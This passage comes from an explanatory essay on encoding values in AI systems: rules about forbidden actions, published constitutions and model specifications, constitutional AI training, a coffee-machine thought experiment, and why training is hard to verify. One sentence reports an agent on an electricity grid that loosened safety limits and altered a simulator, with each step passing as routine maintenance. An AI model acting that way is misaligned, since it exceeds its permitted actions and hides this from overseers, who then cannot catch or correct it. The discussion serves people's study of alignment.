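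This would make the prior much smaller, because designers would need the machine to recognise only a limited class of actions, not the value of every possible future. Borderline cases could still be hard to recognise. The agent on Marklund and colleagues' electricity grid loosened safety limits and altered a simulator, and each step could pass for routine maintenance. A rule about actions also wouldn't make the machine useful, so developers would still have to teach it what people want from day to day. But mistakes in that teaching would do less damage if the machine kept refusing the forbidden actions.

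### Constitutions and model specifications

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Both describe in ordinary language how the company wants its models to behave. The values in them are hand-written, since people at the companies chose and worded them.

A document like this contains almost nothing from Taylor's list. It doesn't define a state of the world, give the probability of each outcome or describe how people make mistakes. It can use a word like "harm" without defining it in terms of atoms because the model has already learned how people use the word. In Anthropic's original version of the method, from 2022, a language model read a principle and picked which of two answers fitted it better. These picks replaced human raters' harmlessness comparisons, and a reward model learned from them as in ordinary RLHF.

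Suppose the designers of the coffee machine use a language model and write one instruction: "Serve the drink this person would want on reflection." One morning, the habitual coffee drinker mentions that they sleep badly and keep meaning to switch to tea. The earlier machine could not use this remark, and after 100 cups it gave the wrong answer a probability close to 1. The new machine can treat the remark as a reason to offer tea, even though nobody wrote a model of habit, because the language model has learned what people mean by such remarks.

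If the person says nothing, the machine has to rely on what it has learned about people in general. It may guess well, but its designers don't know its prior odds. The designers of the first machine had at least written down 1 to 99 and could change it. This machine's designers also can't be sure that the model interprets "on reflection" as they do, or that its next version will interpret it the same way.

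The instruction also leaves the designers with decisions that no amount of text can make for them. If a person who has said they want to sleep better asks for coffee at midnight, the machine has to give priority to either the request or the earlier remark. A model can predict what most people would say about this, but the designers still have to choose whether the machine should follow the values of most people, this person or the company that sells it. They can write that choice into the document or leave it to whatever the model happened to learn in training.

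Written principles partly address the complaint about incomplete contracts. When a contract has a gap, a court asks what the parties probably intended, and a language model can make a similar inference about its instructions. A designer who forgets to mention lava can hope that the model will still treat it as dangerous. This is an advantage over a reward function that gives lava an arbitrary score.

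It is much harder to tell whether training has worked. Lambert notes that the Model Spec documents what OpenAI intends, but that outsiders can't check whether the trained model reflects the instructions given to raters, because the companies keep their data and methods private. Methods like Patel and colleagues' could help by inferring a reward from a model's answers and comparing it with the Model Spec. But they would first have to work for values that, unlike toxicity, have no program to supply the true score.
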